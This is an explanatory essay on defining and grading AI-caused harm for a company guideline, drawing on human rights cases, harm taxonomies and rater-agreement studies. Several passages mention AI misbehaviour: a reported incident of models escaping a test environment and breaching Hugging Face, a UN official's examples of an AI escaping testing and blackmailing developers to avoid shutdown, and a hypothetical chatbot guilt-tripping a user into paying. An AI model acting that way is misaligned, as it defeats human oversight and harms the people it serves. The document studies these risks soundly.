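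Separating the groups also changes the comparison with the old check. If the manual check had spread its 1,350 mistakes evenly, 270 would have fallen on the minority and 1,080 on everyone else. Under the model, the minority would then face 210 more mistakes and everyone else 760 fewer. The total would still fall by 550, so a report that gave only the total would show an improvement for the city but not that the model had made things worse for the minority.

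### The grades, right by right

Before grading, the city has to describe its levels. These descriptions are examples, and another drafter might draw the lines elsewhere.

| Level | Gravity | Effort to undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An annoyance | The city can correct it in days, at no cost to the person |
| Medium | A real but limited loss | The person has to spend time or money |
| High | The person cannot meet basic needs or loses an important opportunity | Recovery takes many months and may be incomplete |
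| Very high | Death, serious injury, or loss of liberty, home or family | Full recovery is impossible or very unlikely |

A harm's severity grade is the higher of two grades, one for its gravity and one for the effort needed to undo it. The severity grade rises by one level if the harm reaches at least half of the relevant group, but a small reach never lowers it. As in the UN's approach, one criterion can be enough to make a harm severe, but wide reach alone cannot turn an annoyance into a catastrophe. This method still gives numbers slightly more weight than the Court of Appeal did when it refused to multiply a negligible impact on Edward Bridges by the number of faces scanned.

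The table applies the rule to five rights in the EU Charter. Likelihood means the chance that the harm will occur at least once next year if the city changes nothing.

| Right | Harm | Gravity | Effort | Reach | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance (Article 34) | 800 people lose eight weeks' income | High | Medium | 0.8% of claimants | High | Very high |
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | The minority bears six times the risk of a wrongful suspension | High | Medium | All 20,000 in the minority | Very high | Very high |
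| Data protection (Article 8) | The city analyses everyone's data | Low | Low | All claimants | Medium | Very high |
| Effective remedy (Article 47) | Letters give no reason, so people cannot tell what to contest | Medium | Medium | All 1,000 people suspended | High | Very high |
| Home and family life (Article 7) | Someone loses their home over unpaid rent | Very high | Very high | A few households | Very high | Medium |

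Under the recommended definition, the analysis in the data protection row is by itself an interference but not a setback, so it would not count as a harm. The city should still record it, because the separate rule against violations applies to it.

The grade for non-discrimination is the most debatable. It counts all 20,000 members of the minority as affected, although 19,520 kept their payments. Counting only the 480 who lost payments would leave the grade at high. The higher grade seems better because the unequal risk affects how secure everyone in the group can feel about next month's income, but a guideline should state which group to count.

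Eviction should be among the first risks the city deals with, even though no one has lost a home so far and the likelihood is only medium. An eviction is very hard to undo, and the city could take the easy precaution of asking people about rent arrears before it stops their payments. It can also address two of the other grades, without waiting for a court, by retesting the model for the minority and giving reasons in its letters.

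The same person can appear in several rows. A woman from the minority who loses eight weeks' income appears in the rows for social assistance, non-discrimination and effective remedy. The city doesn't add the rows together, so this isn't double counting.

### What numbers would do to the result

Suppose the city ignores the advice against scores and turns low, medium, high and very high into 1, 2, 3 and 4. The five severity grades add up to 16, an average of 3.2, which is slightly above "high" and hides the two very high grades. If the city then assesses five more rights that the model hardly affects, such as academic freedom, and gives each a 1, the average falls to 2.1, or about "medium", even though the original five grades haven't changed.

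Multiplying the number of people by the gravity of the harm is no more reliable. If analysing someone's data scores 1 and a wrongful suspension scores 100, the data analysis ranks as the bigger problem, with 100,000 points against 80,000. If a suspension scores 200, the order reverses, and there is no factual basis for choosing 200 over 100.

Ranking harms by the money lost also works poorly. The 800 people went without 1.6 million euros in total. A billing error that takes two euros from each of a million customers costs more, 2 million euros, but hardly any of those customers would swap their loss for two months without an income.

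The city can still use numbers. The counts and rates are the most informative part of the case, but compressing them into one figure is a mistake. Even a simple rate leaves room for risk hacking, as the next table shows. The first row assumes that the model screens everyone once a month, and the fourth assumes that mistakes in different years are independent.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One screening of one claimant leads to a wrongful suspension | 0.07% |
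| The city wrongly suspends a given claimant within a year | 0.8% |
| It wrongly suspends a given member of the minority within a year | 2.4% |
| It wrongly suspends a given member of the minority at least once in ten years | 22% |
| A given suspension is wrong | 80% |
| The city wrongly suspends somebody within a year | Practically 100% |

All six figures describe the same model, but a supplier would advertise the first and a journalist would report the fifth. The guideline should therefore specify in advance which events to report. A reasonable minimum for a system like this is the number of wrongful suspensions, the yearly rate for each group, and the share of suspensions that are wrongful. The city also has to look for its mistakes, because if it had recorded only successful appeals, and its letters gave people nothing to appeal against, it might have reported almost no harm.

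### SyRI

Two real cases of this kind in the Netherlands differ much as a violation differs from a setback. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal scheme that let Dutch authorities combine personal data from many government sources, including data on work, taxes, debts and benefits. Software then identified people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A match produced a report that the person was worth investigating, but it did not stop their payments.

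Civil rights organisations, a trade union and two well-known writers challenged the scheme. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the public could check how the system selected people. The authorities had used the scheme in poor neighbourhoods, so the judges were also concerned that it might discriminate, and they could not tell whether the safeguards were good enough. The government did not appeal.

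Nobody had to prove that SyRI had cost them money. As in Cardiff, the flaw was in the rules, and it affected everyone whose data the authorities could use. In a guideline, most of what was wrong with SyRI would therefore fall under the separate rule against violations. In the invented city, data protection has the lowest grade, yet it could lead to the largest legal defeat. If the city kept the model's criteria secret, the same objection would apply to all 100,000 claimants, however few mistakes the model made.

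### The childcare benefits scandal

In the other case, people suffered enormous setbacks. For years, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded back a full year's childcare benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. People lost savings, jobs and homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

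From 2013 the authority selected applications for closer checks using a model that included Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. On the city's scale, the harms to social assistance, non-discrimination, and home and family life would all rate very high. The state later offered each recognised victim at least 30,000 euros. Under the UN's test, this reduces the severity only as far as it restores victims to their situation before the harm, and even if the money clears their debts, it cannot make up for the years they spent paying them.

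The scandal also shows how much a finding of harm depends on the comparison. More than a thousand children of affected parents had been taken into care, and much of the public blamed the tax authority. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made children more likely to be taken into care. This finding concerns averages, so it does not rule out that the debts led to particular parents losing their children. Anyone grading the harm to family life has to say whether they are assessing the group or each family.

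The model contributed to the harm by selecting people for checks, but the ruinous debts came from the rule requiring full repayment and from the officials and courts that applied it for years. Assessing only the model's accuracy would have missed the main reason the harm was so severe.

In the invented city, too, the eight-week suspension does more damage than the model's error rate suggests, and the city can change it without touching the software. If the city kept paying people while it investigated, the 800 wrongful suspensions would become 800 unnecessary inquiries. This would cost at most 400,000 euros in payments to the 200 people who were not entitled to them, some of which the city could recover. At present, the city withholds 1.6 million euros from people who were entitled to it. Because the less intrusive alternative would cost so little, the city would struggle to show that the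 suspensions are necessary.

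## What a rights-based definition leaves out

The invented city could grade the harm to each right because every victim was a living person whom the EU Charter protects. Some AI harms have no such victim, and others damage interests that no right covers. A drafter can usually cover both kinds by adding a clause. Harms that nobody can prove or take to court are harder to address, because a guideline can't create courts.

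### Animals, ecosystems and people not yet born

Suppose a company sells a system that monitors chicken sheds and calculates how many birds a farmer can pack in before deaths start to reduce profits. Farmers stock their sheds accordingly, and millions of birds live in worse conditions. The system works as advertised and can do so without interfering with anyone's human rights. The EU treaties recognise animals as sentient and require the EU to consider their welfare in areas such as farming, but they do not give animals rights.

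Feinberg's account of harm extends to animals quite easily. He argued in 1974 that animals can have rights because they have interests, whereas plants have none. Ecosystems are more difficult, because it isn't clear that anything matters to a marsh. Human rights lawyers can point out that the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022. That right helps people who live beside a marsh that a data centre dries out, but it does little for a remote marsh that nobody uses. Ecuador's constitution has given nature rights of its own since 2008, and few countries have followed. A drafter can protect the marsh without deciding whether it has interests:

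*The rule against harm also covers animals that can suffer. Anyone who uses this system must treat lasting damage to an ecosystem as they would treat a harm, whether or not people depend on it.*

A rights-based definition may also leave out people who are not yet born. An AI system could design cheap food packaging that slowly contaminates groundwater and makes people ill from the 2070s, most of whom have not been born yet. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2021 that people who do not exist yet have no fundamental rights now. It still struck down part of a climate law, because the law postponed so many emission cuts that it threatened the future freedom of the young people who brought the case.

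But the victims will have rights by the time they fall ill, and nothing in the idea of a setback requires the victim to be alive when the company acts. The company might argue that the packaging changed so many lives that different people were born, who owe it their existence. The recommended baseline answers this, because a person in 2075 is entitled to expect water that does not make her ill. Unlike the blind child in the fertility clinic example, she is born healthy and then loses her health. One sentence is enough: *It makes no difference whether the person harmed was alive when the company built or sold the system.*

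AI systems might one day count as victims. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for legal personhood, which include sentience and the capacity for self-governance, but that later systems might. They conclude that US law would still allow people to switch off a system that met these criteria in almost every case relevant to safety, provided that its weights and state are kept so that someone can restart it. They compare this with quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people's liberty for public safety, and think permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A guideline written today can reasonably leave AI victims out, and if Alexander and Simon are right, including them later would not mean giving up the off-switch.

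### Harm to a society

A mayoral campaign uses AI to build psychological profiles of 60,000 voters and sends each voter a different message designed to play on their fears. No voter can show that the message changed their vote, and most would not claim it hurt them. Yet many people would say the campaign damaged the election.

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) starts from Feinberg's idea of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Her main example is a face-recognition system that is biased against people of colour. The system harms an individual when it leads to discrimination against that person. The collective harm to people of colour is the sum of those individual harms. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens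 equally. Her other examples of societal harm are the manipulation of voters, which damages democracy, and opaque systems that help officials make decisions, which weaken the rule of law because the officials can no longer properly justify what they decide.

Smuha gives three reasons why individual rights often fail to stop such practices:

- The knowledge gap problem is that people may not notice the harm, or may be unable to prove what caused it.
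- The threshold problem is that each person's loss may be too small to be worth the cost of a complaint.
- The egocentrism problem is that people can consent to a practice for their own benefit, although it affects others. A voter who gives an app her data in return for a discount may help a campaign to target her neighbour.

Societal harm may not need a separate kind of victim. Smuha describes the interest in an equal society as one that people share, which suggests that individuals hold it. If so, Feinberg's definition can cover the mayoral election as long as the list of interests includes fair elections, and a drafter need not decide whether a society is more than its members. That interest must be listed because each voter's share of the setback would be too small to attract attention.

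Human rights law can also address some widely shared harms. The European Convention's first protocol requires free elections, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights let an association of older Swiss women complain about their country's climate policy, although it rejected the complaints of four individual members because the policy did not affect them severely enough. But the court justified hearing the association's complaint by the special features of climate change, so it may not do the same for AI.

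Smuha takes her remedies from environmental law. She proposes mandatory impact assessments on which the public can comment, independent monitoring, and rights to information, participation and access to courts that do not depend on individual harm. A company can adopt a modest version:

*Anyone may complain that this system damages fair elections, equal treatment or the accountability of public officials. They do not have to show that it affected them personally. The company must investigate and publish its answer.*

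The clause names three interests because "harm to society" alone would invite complaints about almost anything, but it will still be hard to apply where many companies contribute to the same result. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes how design decisions that are each lawful can together change what people know, how they judge information and what they choose. It argues that EU law is poorly suited to such effects because the law focuses on identifiable harms to individuals. It also acknowledges that the effects are hard to attribute to any one company. A baseline of "what would have happened without this system" is therefore misleading, since removing any single system might change very little. A better baseline in such cases is what would have happened if every company had made that design choice differently.

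### Small losses to many people

A delivery app's pricing model adds 40 cents to orders from customers it predicts will not check the bill. Across five million orders, this comes to two million euros. Getting 40 cents back would take a customer half an hour, so nobody complains, and a company that counts only complaints will record no harm.

The right to property covers small sums in principle. In practice, the European Court of Human Rights can refuse to hear a complaint if the applicant has not suffered a "significant disadvantage", and the judges in the South Wales case refused to add up negligible impacts. Consumer law is more useful here. Since 2023 EU countries have had to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, and these organisations can ask for compensation as well as an end to the practice. A guideline can go further and do without the lawsuit:

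*Losses of the same kind count together if the same system or policy caused them. The company must publish the total and repay it without waiting for complaints.*

The words "of the same kind" matter because adding up a harm across many people does not measure how severe it is. If a telephone chatbot wastes ten minutes for each of six million callers, the total is a million hours, or about 114 years, which is longer than most lives. That is a good reason to fix the chatbot, but it would be absurd to treat the delay as if it were as bad as a death. The total is useful for working out how much the company has to put right.

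### Lost work

A freelance translator loses two thirds of her income in a year because her clients have switched to AI. Nobody has dismissed her, broken a contract or discriminated against her. The same is true of a graduate who cannot find a first job because companies have automated the tasks beginners used to do.

Defining harm as a violation of rights misses both cases. Human rights law is still relevant to them, because Article 23 of the Universal Declaration includes the right to work and to "protection against unemployment". Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (2026), which examined AI partly in terms of this right, found the net effect on jobs inconclusive but warned that AI may displace workers and leave fewer entry-level jobs for young people. The right mainly concerns what a state does for people who need work, such as training them or paying benefits, and does not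 oblige the translator's clients to keep hiring her.

The translator has still suffered a setback, since her livelihood is worse than it would have been without AI. The difficulty is that the same is true of everyone who loses customers to a better product, so a company would have to record harms that it could never count. It is more practical to limit the duty than to deny that the loss is a harm:

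*An organisation that uses this system to replace paid work must record how many employees and regular freelancers lose work as a direct result, tell them in advance and help them find other work.*

This covers the translator if she worked regularly for an organisation bound by the guideline, but not the graduate, because nobody can identify the jobs that companies would otherwise have offered her. Governments are better placed than any one company to act for people like her.

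### Manipulation

A lonely man tries to cancel his subscription to a companion chatbot. The chatbot has learned that he responds to guilt, so it tells him how much it will miss him, and he keeps paying 20 euros a month. He agreed to the use of his data and can afford the fee. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't apply here.

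None of the main human rights instruments mentions manipulation. In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four new rights in response to brain technology: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty is roughly the right of people to decide what happens in their own minds. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Others prefer to ban particular practices. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a ban on using AI for subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate profiling (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

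Existing rights may protect more than supporters of new rights assume. Freedom of thought is absolute under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the EU Charter already protects mental integrity. Courts have hardly applied either right to persuasive software, so nobody knows where they would draw the line between manipulation and ordinary persuasion. But a new right would start with no case law.

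Listing control over one's decisions as an interest would again turn every violation into a harm, so it seems better to list the ability itself and prohibit the practice separately:

*The interests on this list include the ability to make and change one's own decisions. Separately, nobody may use this system to influence people by hidden means or by exploiting a weakness that it has detected.*

The chatbot breaks the separate rule even if the man enjoys every conversation. If he becomes too dependent on it to leave, he has also been harmed.

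### Harms that nobody can prove

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether existing law protects people from harm caused by AI, drawing on over 70 pieces of written evidence and ten oral hearings. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the law "patchy and confused" and concludes that people will be harmed by AI without being able to get redress. The report concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy.

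One of the practices the committee heard about was software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Suppose that such software flags a warehouse worker and her employer dismisses her. Before she can get a remedy for what the software did, she has several things to do:

1. Find out that the employer used AI. The committee found that people often do not know.
2. Find out why the software flagged her. The committee describes AI systems as opaque, so even the employer may be unable to tell her.
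3. Show that she would have kept her job without it.
4. Identify who is legally responsible. The committee found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks.

The third step can defeat a justified claim even if the evidence about the software is good. Suppose the software raises dismissals at the warehouse from 40 to 60 a year, without saving anyone's job. Then 20 people have lost their jobs because of it. But if nothing distinguishes them from the other 40, each of the 60 can show only a one-in-three chance that the software caused their dismissal. English civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so all 60 could lose if their claims depended on this point.

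Her position also depends on who employs her, because the Human Rights Act directly binds only public authorities and bodies that perform public functions. She can rely on her right to private life if she works for a city council, but if she works for a supermarket that uses identical software, she generally needs a claim under employment, equality or data protection law. The same treatment could therefore violate her rights in law when the council is responsible but not when the supermarket is.

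These are weaknesses in enforcement, and replacing rights with another definition of harm would not remove them. Courts applying human rights law have sometimes accepted claims despite missing proof. The judges in the Moscow face-recognition case accepted that police had used the technology although the protester could not prove it. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy over decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, without requiring residents to prove that the waste had caused particular illnesses. Both cases were against states, though, and a private company could not have been the defendant in either.

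Legislation can do more. An EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and lets courts presume, in some complex cases, that a defect caused the damage. It is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help the dismissed worker.

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI law (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It says everyone in the supply chain should have due diligence duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk, and high-risk systems should need approval in advance. At present, UK regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The committee also wants a single regulator that can impose sanctions, and warns that having a human somewhere in the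 process does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline has passed without any commitments.

In the meantime, a company can give people some of what the law does not:

*The company makes sure that people know when this system has contributed to a decision against them, and gives them a record of what it contributed. If the loss is of a kind that the system is known to cause, the company treats the system as the cause unless it can show otherwise.*

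Under this clause, all 60 warehouse workers could have their dismissals reviewed. The company would sometimes compensate people the software had not harmed, and some companies will refuse to accept that. The alternative is to compensate nobody, including the 20 who lost their jobs because of the software.

### Whether the list is universal

A company wants to train a music model on recordings of an Indigenous people's ceremonial songs. Every singer agrees and receives payment. Under the community's customs, however, the songs belong to the community, and no individual has the authority to sell them. A drafter who works only from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights will probably find no violation, since the singers consented.

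Critics have long said that the Declaration reflects Western values and treats people mainly as individuals. The American Anthropological Association raised this concern in 1947, while the Declaration was being drafted. In 1948 the UN had only 58 members, and European powers still ruled most of Africa and large parts of Asia. Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration, none voted against, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

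Defenders point to the treaties that states have signed since 1948. Alexander and Simon cite UN figures that every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties and about 80% of countries have ratified four or more. This is better evidence than the 1948 vote, but one treaty out of nine is a low threshold. States can also ratify a treaty with reservations or ignore it afterwards, and a government's acceptance of a treaty doesn't show what its people believe.

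Regional texts are the stronger reply to the charge of individualism, because states outside the West wrote some of them to reflect their own priorities. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 includes rights of peoples as well as individuals, and lists individuals' duties to their families and communities. The UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples recognises their right to control their cultural heritage, which is directly relevant to the songs. So the charge is fair against a short list taken from the Universal Declaration or the EU Charter, but much weaker against human rights instruments as a whole.

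A rights-based definition also leaves open who gets to interpret these texts. According to a United Nations report, groups in the global South have limited access to the networks that work on AI accountability. Most of the face recognition cases that a drafter can consult are also European. A guideline for worldwide use should therefore name the regional charter that applies in each place, and could add: *If this system uses a community's cultural heritage, the company needs the community's agreement as well as that of individual members.* Members of a community will sometimes disagree about who speaks for it, and no clause can settle that in advance. Still, any of these instruments has a much stronger claim to universality than a definition of harm that a company invents for itself.

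### Catastrophic risk

If an AI system helped someone release a deadly virus, the right to life would clearly be at stake. Alexander and Simon argue that states already have a duty to protect people from catastrophic harm by AI, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life and security and states can be responsible for failing to stop killings by others. They add that causing human extinction would probably be a crime against humanity.

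The principle is sound, but the tests that courts use fit catastrophic AI risk badly. Alexander and Simon cite *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of identified people, and found that the British police had not failed in this duty. The risk that a model might help a stranger kill an unknown number of people in three years' time would not meet that test.

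The court requires more of states when an industry is dangerous. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane had exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The court held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities in advance. This duty suits AI much better than the one in *Osman*, but the judgment came eleven years after the explosion, and nobody could bring such a case after human extinction.

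Prevention therefore depends mainly on legislators and regulators, who can use rights as a reason to act early. The UK committee did so in its recommendation, quoted by Rijo, to prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he called for international red lines, and his examples of excessive power were an AI that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. The council cannot bind states. The EU's AI Act contains binding prohibitions, but they concern uses such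 as social scoring, not a system's capabilities.

For a company, the clause could read: *A credible risk of mass death is a matter for this guideline before anyone has died. The company must publish in advance the test results that would make it stop developing or offering a system.*

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some human rights advocates worry about giving catastrophe this much attention. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that warnings from AI companies' leaders about runaway systems and extinction have dominated the debate and drawn attention away from what AI is already doing to people. In their view, these warnings present risk as a property of the model, so responsibility falls to the companies and technical experts who test it, and questions about rights, accountability and remedies get less attention.

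Domino and Weedon's main example is the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation did not cover governance, but it described several human decisions that contributed to the breach. Domino and Weedon think the news coverage should have said more about those decisions and about the consequences for users and other companies.

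This is a fair criticism of how people described the incident, but it does not show that attention to catastrophe takes anything away from people such as victims of a biased hiring system. The best evidence on public opinion suggests that it does not. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time or how companies spend their money, so attention to catastrophe could still divert either from present harms.

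Türk and the UK committee treated both present harms and catastrophic risk as human rights problems. The committee's announcement leaves out the proposed ban on superintelligence and focuses on present harms. A company guideline can help prevent neglect of either by requiring a separate report on each, so that a long document about catastrophic risk cannot replace a count of wrongful rejections.

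### Broader lists of harm

Instead of patching a list of rights, a drafter could start from a taxonomy of AI harms. One of the most cited is by Renee Shelby and colleagues (2023). As Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali summarise it in *ECHO*, the taxonomy has five types:

- allocative harms, such as losing a job, housing or medical care;
- quality-of-service harms, when a system works worse for some groups;
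- interpersonal harms, such as loss of privacy or control;
- representational harms, such as stereotypes and the erasure of a group's identity;
- social system harms, such as deeper inequality or environmental damage.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, by Javed Khan and Sharmila Rahman Prithula, lists more than 66 harms in eleven categories. Its possible victims include the dead, public institutions, crops and extraterrestrial life.

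| Case | Universal Declaration | Shelby and colleagues | Khan and Prithula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens suffer in overcrowded sheds | Not covered | No type of its own | Harm to animals |
| An image generator draws every surgeon as a man | Covered only if it leads to discrimination | Representational harm | No type of its own |
| A voice assistant fails to understand a regional accent | Possibly discrimination | Quality-of-service harm | Possibly algorithmic discrimination |
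| A company clones a dead singer's voice | Not covered, except perhaps through her family's rights | No type of its own | The dead can be victims |
| A translator loses her clients to AI | Protection against unemployment, owed by the state | Economic loss | Job loss and economic insecurity |

The taxonomies are good at finding cases that a list of rights would miss. The stereotyped images of surgeons are perhaps the best example, because each image is trivial and no particular woman can complain about it. Rights still partly cover this case, because the UN convention on discrimination against women requires states to work against stereotypes about the sexes.

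The taxonomies lack authority. No state has agreed to them, no court applies them, and they do not specify who must prevent or repair a harm. Khan and Prithula try to supply some authority by rating each category under eleven ethical theories, from directly unethical to neutral. They report statistically significant consensus on all eleven categories. But the reported figures correspond to a test of whether the average rating differs from neutral, and none of the ratings was neutral, so the result was practically guaranteed. It shows that the two researchers consider each category objectionable to some degree under every theory, which is plausible but does not settle what a company owes anyone.

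The list also includes causes of harm, such as exposure to a cyberattack, and its categories overlap. Surveillance, loss of social privacy and loss of financial privacy are three separate entries, so two people recording the same leak could easily put it under different ones.

A taxonomy is more useful for checking a draft than for replacing it. Tantalaki and colleagues wrote short scenarios about biased diagnosis and hiring systems, then asked people and a language model which of the harms in Shelby's taxonomy each scenario might cause. The answers varied with the setting and the role of the person affected. The answers show expected harms rather than observed ones, but a drafter can use the same exercise to look for harms that no clause covers yet.

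## Whether people and AI models can apply the definition

A definition of harm is useful only if people who apply it separately tend to reach the same verdict. Companies increasingly use AI models to screen requests and judge other models' answers, so the models have to apply such definitions too. Most of the evidence so far concerns the word "harm" without a definition, or human rights in general.

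### How far people disagree about harm

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harm of 150 requests to an AI assistant, assuming the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about how to traffic children across borders. The raters received no definition of harm and relied on their own values for everything in between.

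To find borderline requests, the researchers took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. A program then picked 150 of the 62,612 resulting prompts, 64% of them from the middle three levels. The raters came from a recruitment website, and the researchers excluded eight others who failed attention checks.

People agreed about the extremes. The three plainly harmful control requests received an average rating of 92, and the three plainly harmless ones an average of 7. Ratings varied much more in the middle and upper part of the range. For example, people disagreed strongly about a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

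The researchers also tested how well AI models could predict each person's ratings of 50 requests. They first gave some of the models ratings of the other 100 requests.

| Method | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety filter, giving a yes-or-no verdict | 40.3 |
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 without any ratings | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 with the group's average ratings | 25.6 |
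| GPT-5 with the same person's ratings | 19.5 |

GPT-5's error was about a quarter lower when it was given a person's earlier ratings than when it was given the group's average. Part of this gain may only reflect how people use the scale, since someone who rates everything 20 points higher than a neighbour may still rank the requests in the same order. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts did slightly worse than random guessing, mainly because they are scored as 0 or 100, which is far from any rating in the middle.

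The content of a request predicted its rating much better than the rater's characteristics did. Features such as a link to crime or to harming children explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' characteristics explained about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of them. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. A company therefore can't expect to remove most of the disagreement by recruiting a different mix of raters.

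Requests linked to psychological or social harm tended to receive lower ratings than those linked to immediate physical danger. A drafter who wants psychological and social harms to count should name them, because many readers will otherwise give them little weight.

PluriHarms probably overstates everyday disagreement, since its requests were chosen to be borderline. Its ratings also combine how bad the result would be with how likely the person asking is to misuse the answer, so two raters who agree about what harm is could still disagree about the likelihood of misuse. The study did not test whether a definition would have brought the ratings closer together.

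### Agreement on narrower questions

Researchers who test models against human rights give their judges more guidance. Many report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two people each randomly call 90% of cases harmless, they will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa will be 0.

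In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025), two of the researchers labelled headlines written by AI models, for instance by whether a headline corrected a false claim. Their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.80. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for a harder question, whether a model's answer is in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its version of kappa counts close but different labels as partial agreement. The two annotators had also written the questions, so other annotators would probably agree less.

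Even people who have studied the Declaration can disagree about what violates a human right. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), two researchers checked 150 answers for violations. They could not agree whether reluctance to have drug addicts or former members of armed groups as neighbours is a violation or only a personal preference.

In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had two people rate 40 lists of remedies for human rights problems from 1 to 5. An average of at least 4 counted as a pass. The two raters' scores were moderately correlated (0.42), but when the researchers converted each person's scores into passes and fails, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.02. The raters partly agreed on which lists were better, but hardly at all on which were good enough. A definition of harm that names the interests at stake but sets no threshold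 could produce the same result.

### Predicting what a court would decide

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose a way to avoid settling every case in advance. Their proposal is mainly for future AI systems that act with little supervision, and has four steps:

1. States adopt a convention that lists negative rights with wide support, such as the right to life, the right to property and the right not to be tortured.
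2. A system of courts and commissions decides what violates those rights. Behaviour complies with the convention if this body would judge that it does, even if the behaviour is only a plan.
3. Developers train AI systems to predict these decisions from past cases, statutes, human feedback and examples supplied by specialised firms.
4. Before acting, a system estimates how likely each plan is to violate a right and how severe the violation would be. It rejects plans above a fixed level of risk and otherwise favours those with less risk.

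A cleaning robot, for example, could keep a house spotless by locking the family out. It could reject this plan without a specific rule against it, because it could predict that a court would object. A system that is unsure whether a plan is permissible should choose one that clearly is, ask a person, or do nothing where that is safe.

### Whether absolute rules would paralyse a system

Almost everything an AI system does carries a tiny risk of violating someone's rights, so a delivery robot forbidden to take any such risk could not leave the warehouse. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that when the law makes a rule absolute, courts always penalize a violation, but the penalty is finite, so a system can multiply it by the probability of a violation and use the result in its planning. They add that most rights are not absolute and that society already tolerates some risk from technology. Road vehicles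 in the United States, for example, cause about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 registered.

The penalty must be large enough that success at the main task can never outweigh a serious risk. They set it at R/p, where R is the highest reward the system can earn. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if p is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. Suppose R is 100 and the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 1,000. The penalty is then 100,000, and a plan with that risk has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels the best possible reward. If p were instead 0.99, the penalty would be about 101. A plan with a 50% chance of killing someone would then have an expected penalty of only about 50, so a high enough reward could still outweigh it.

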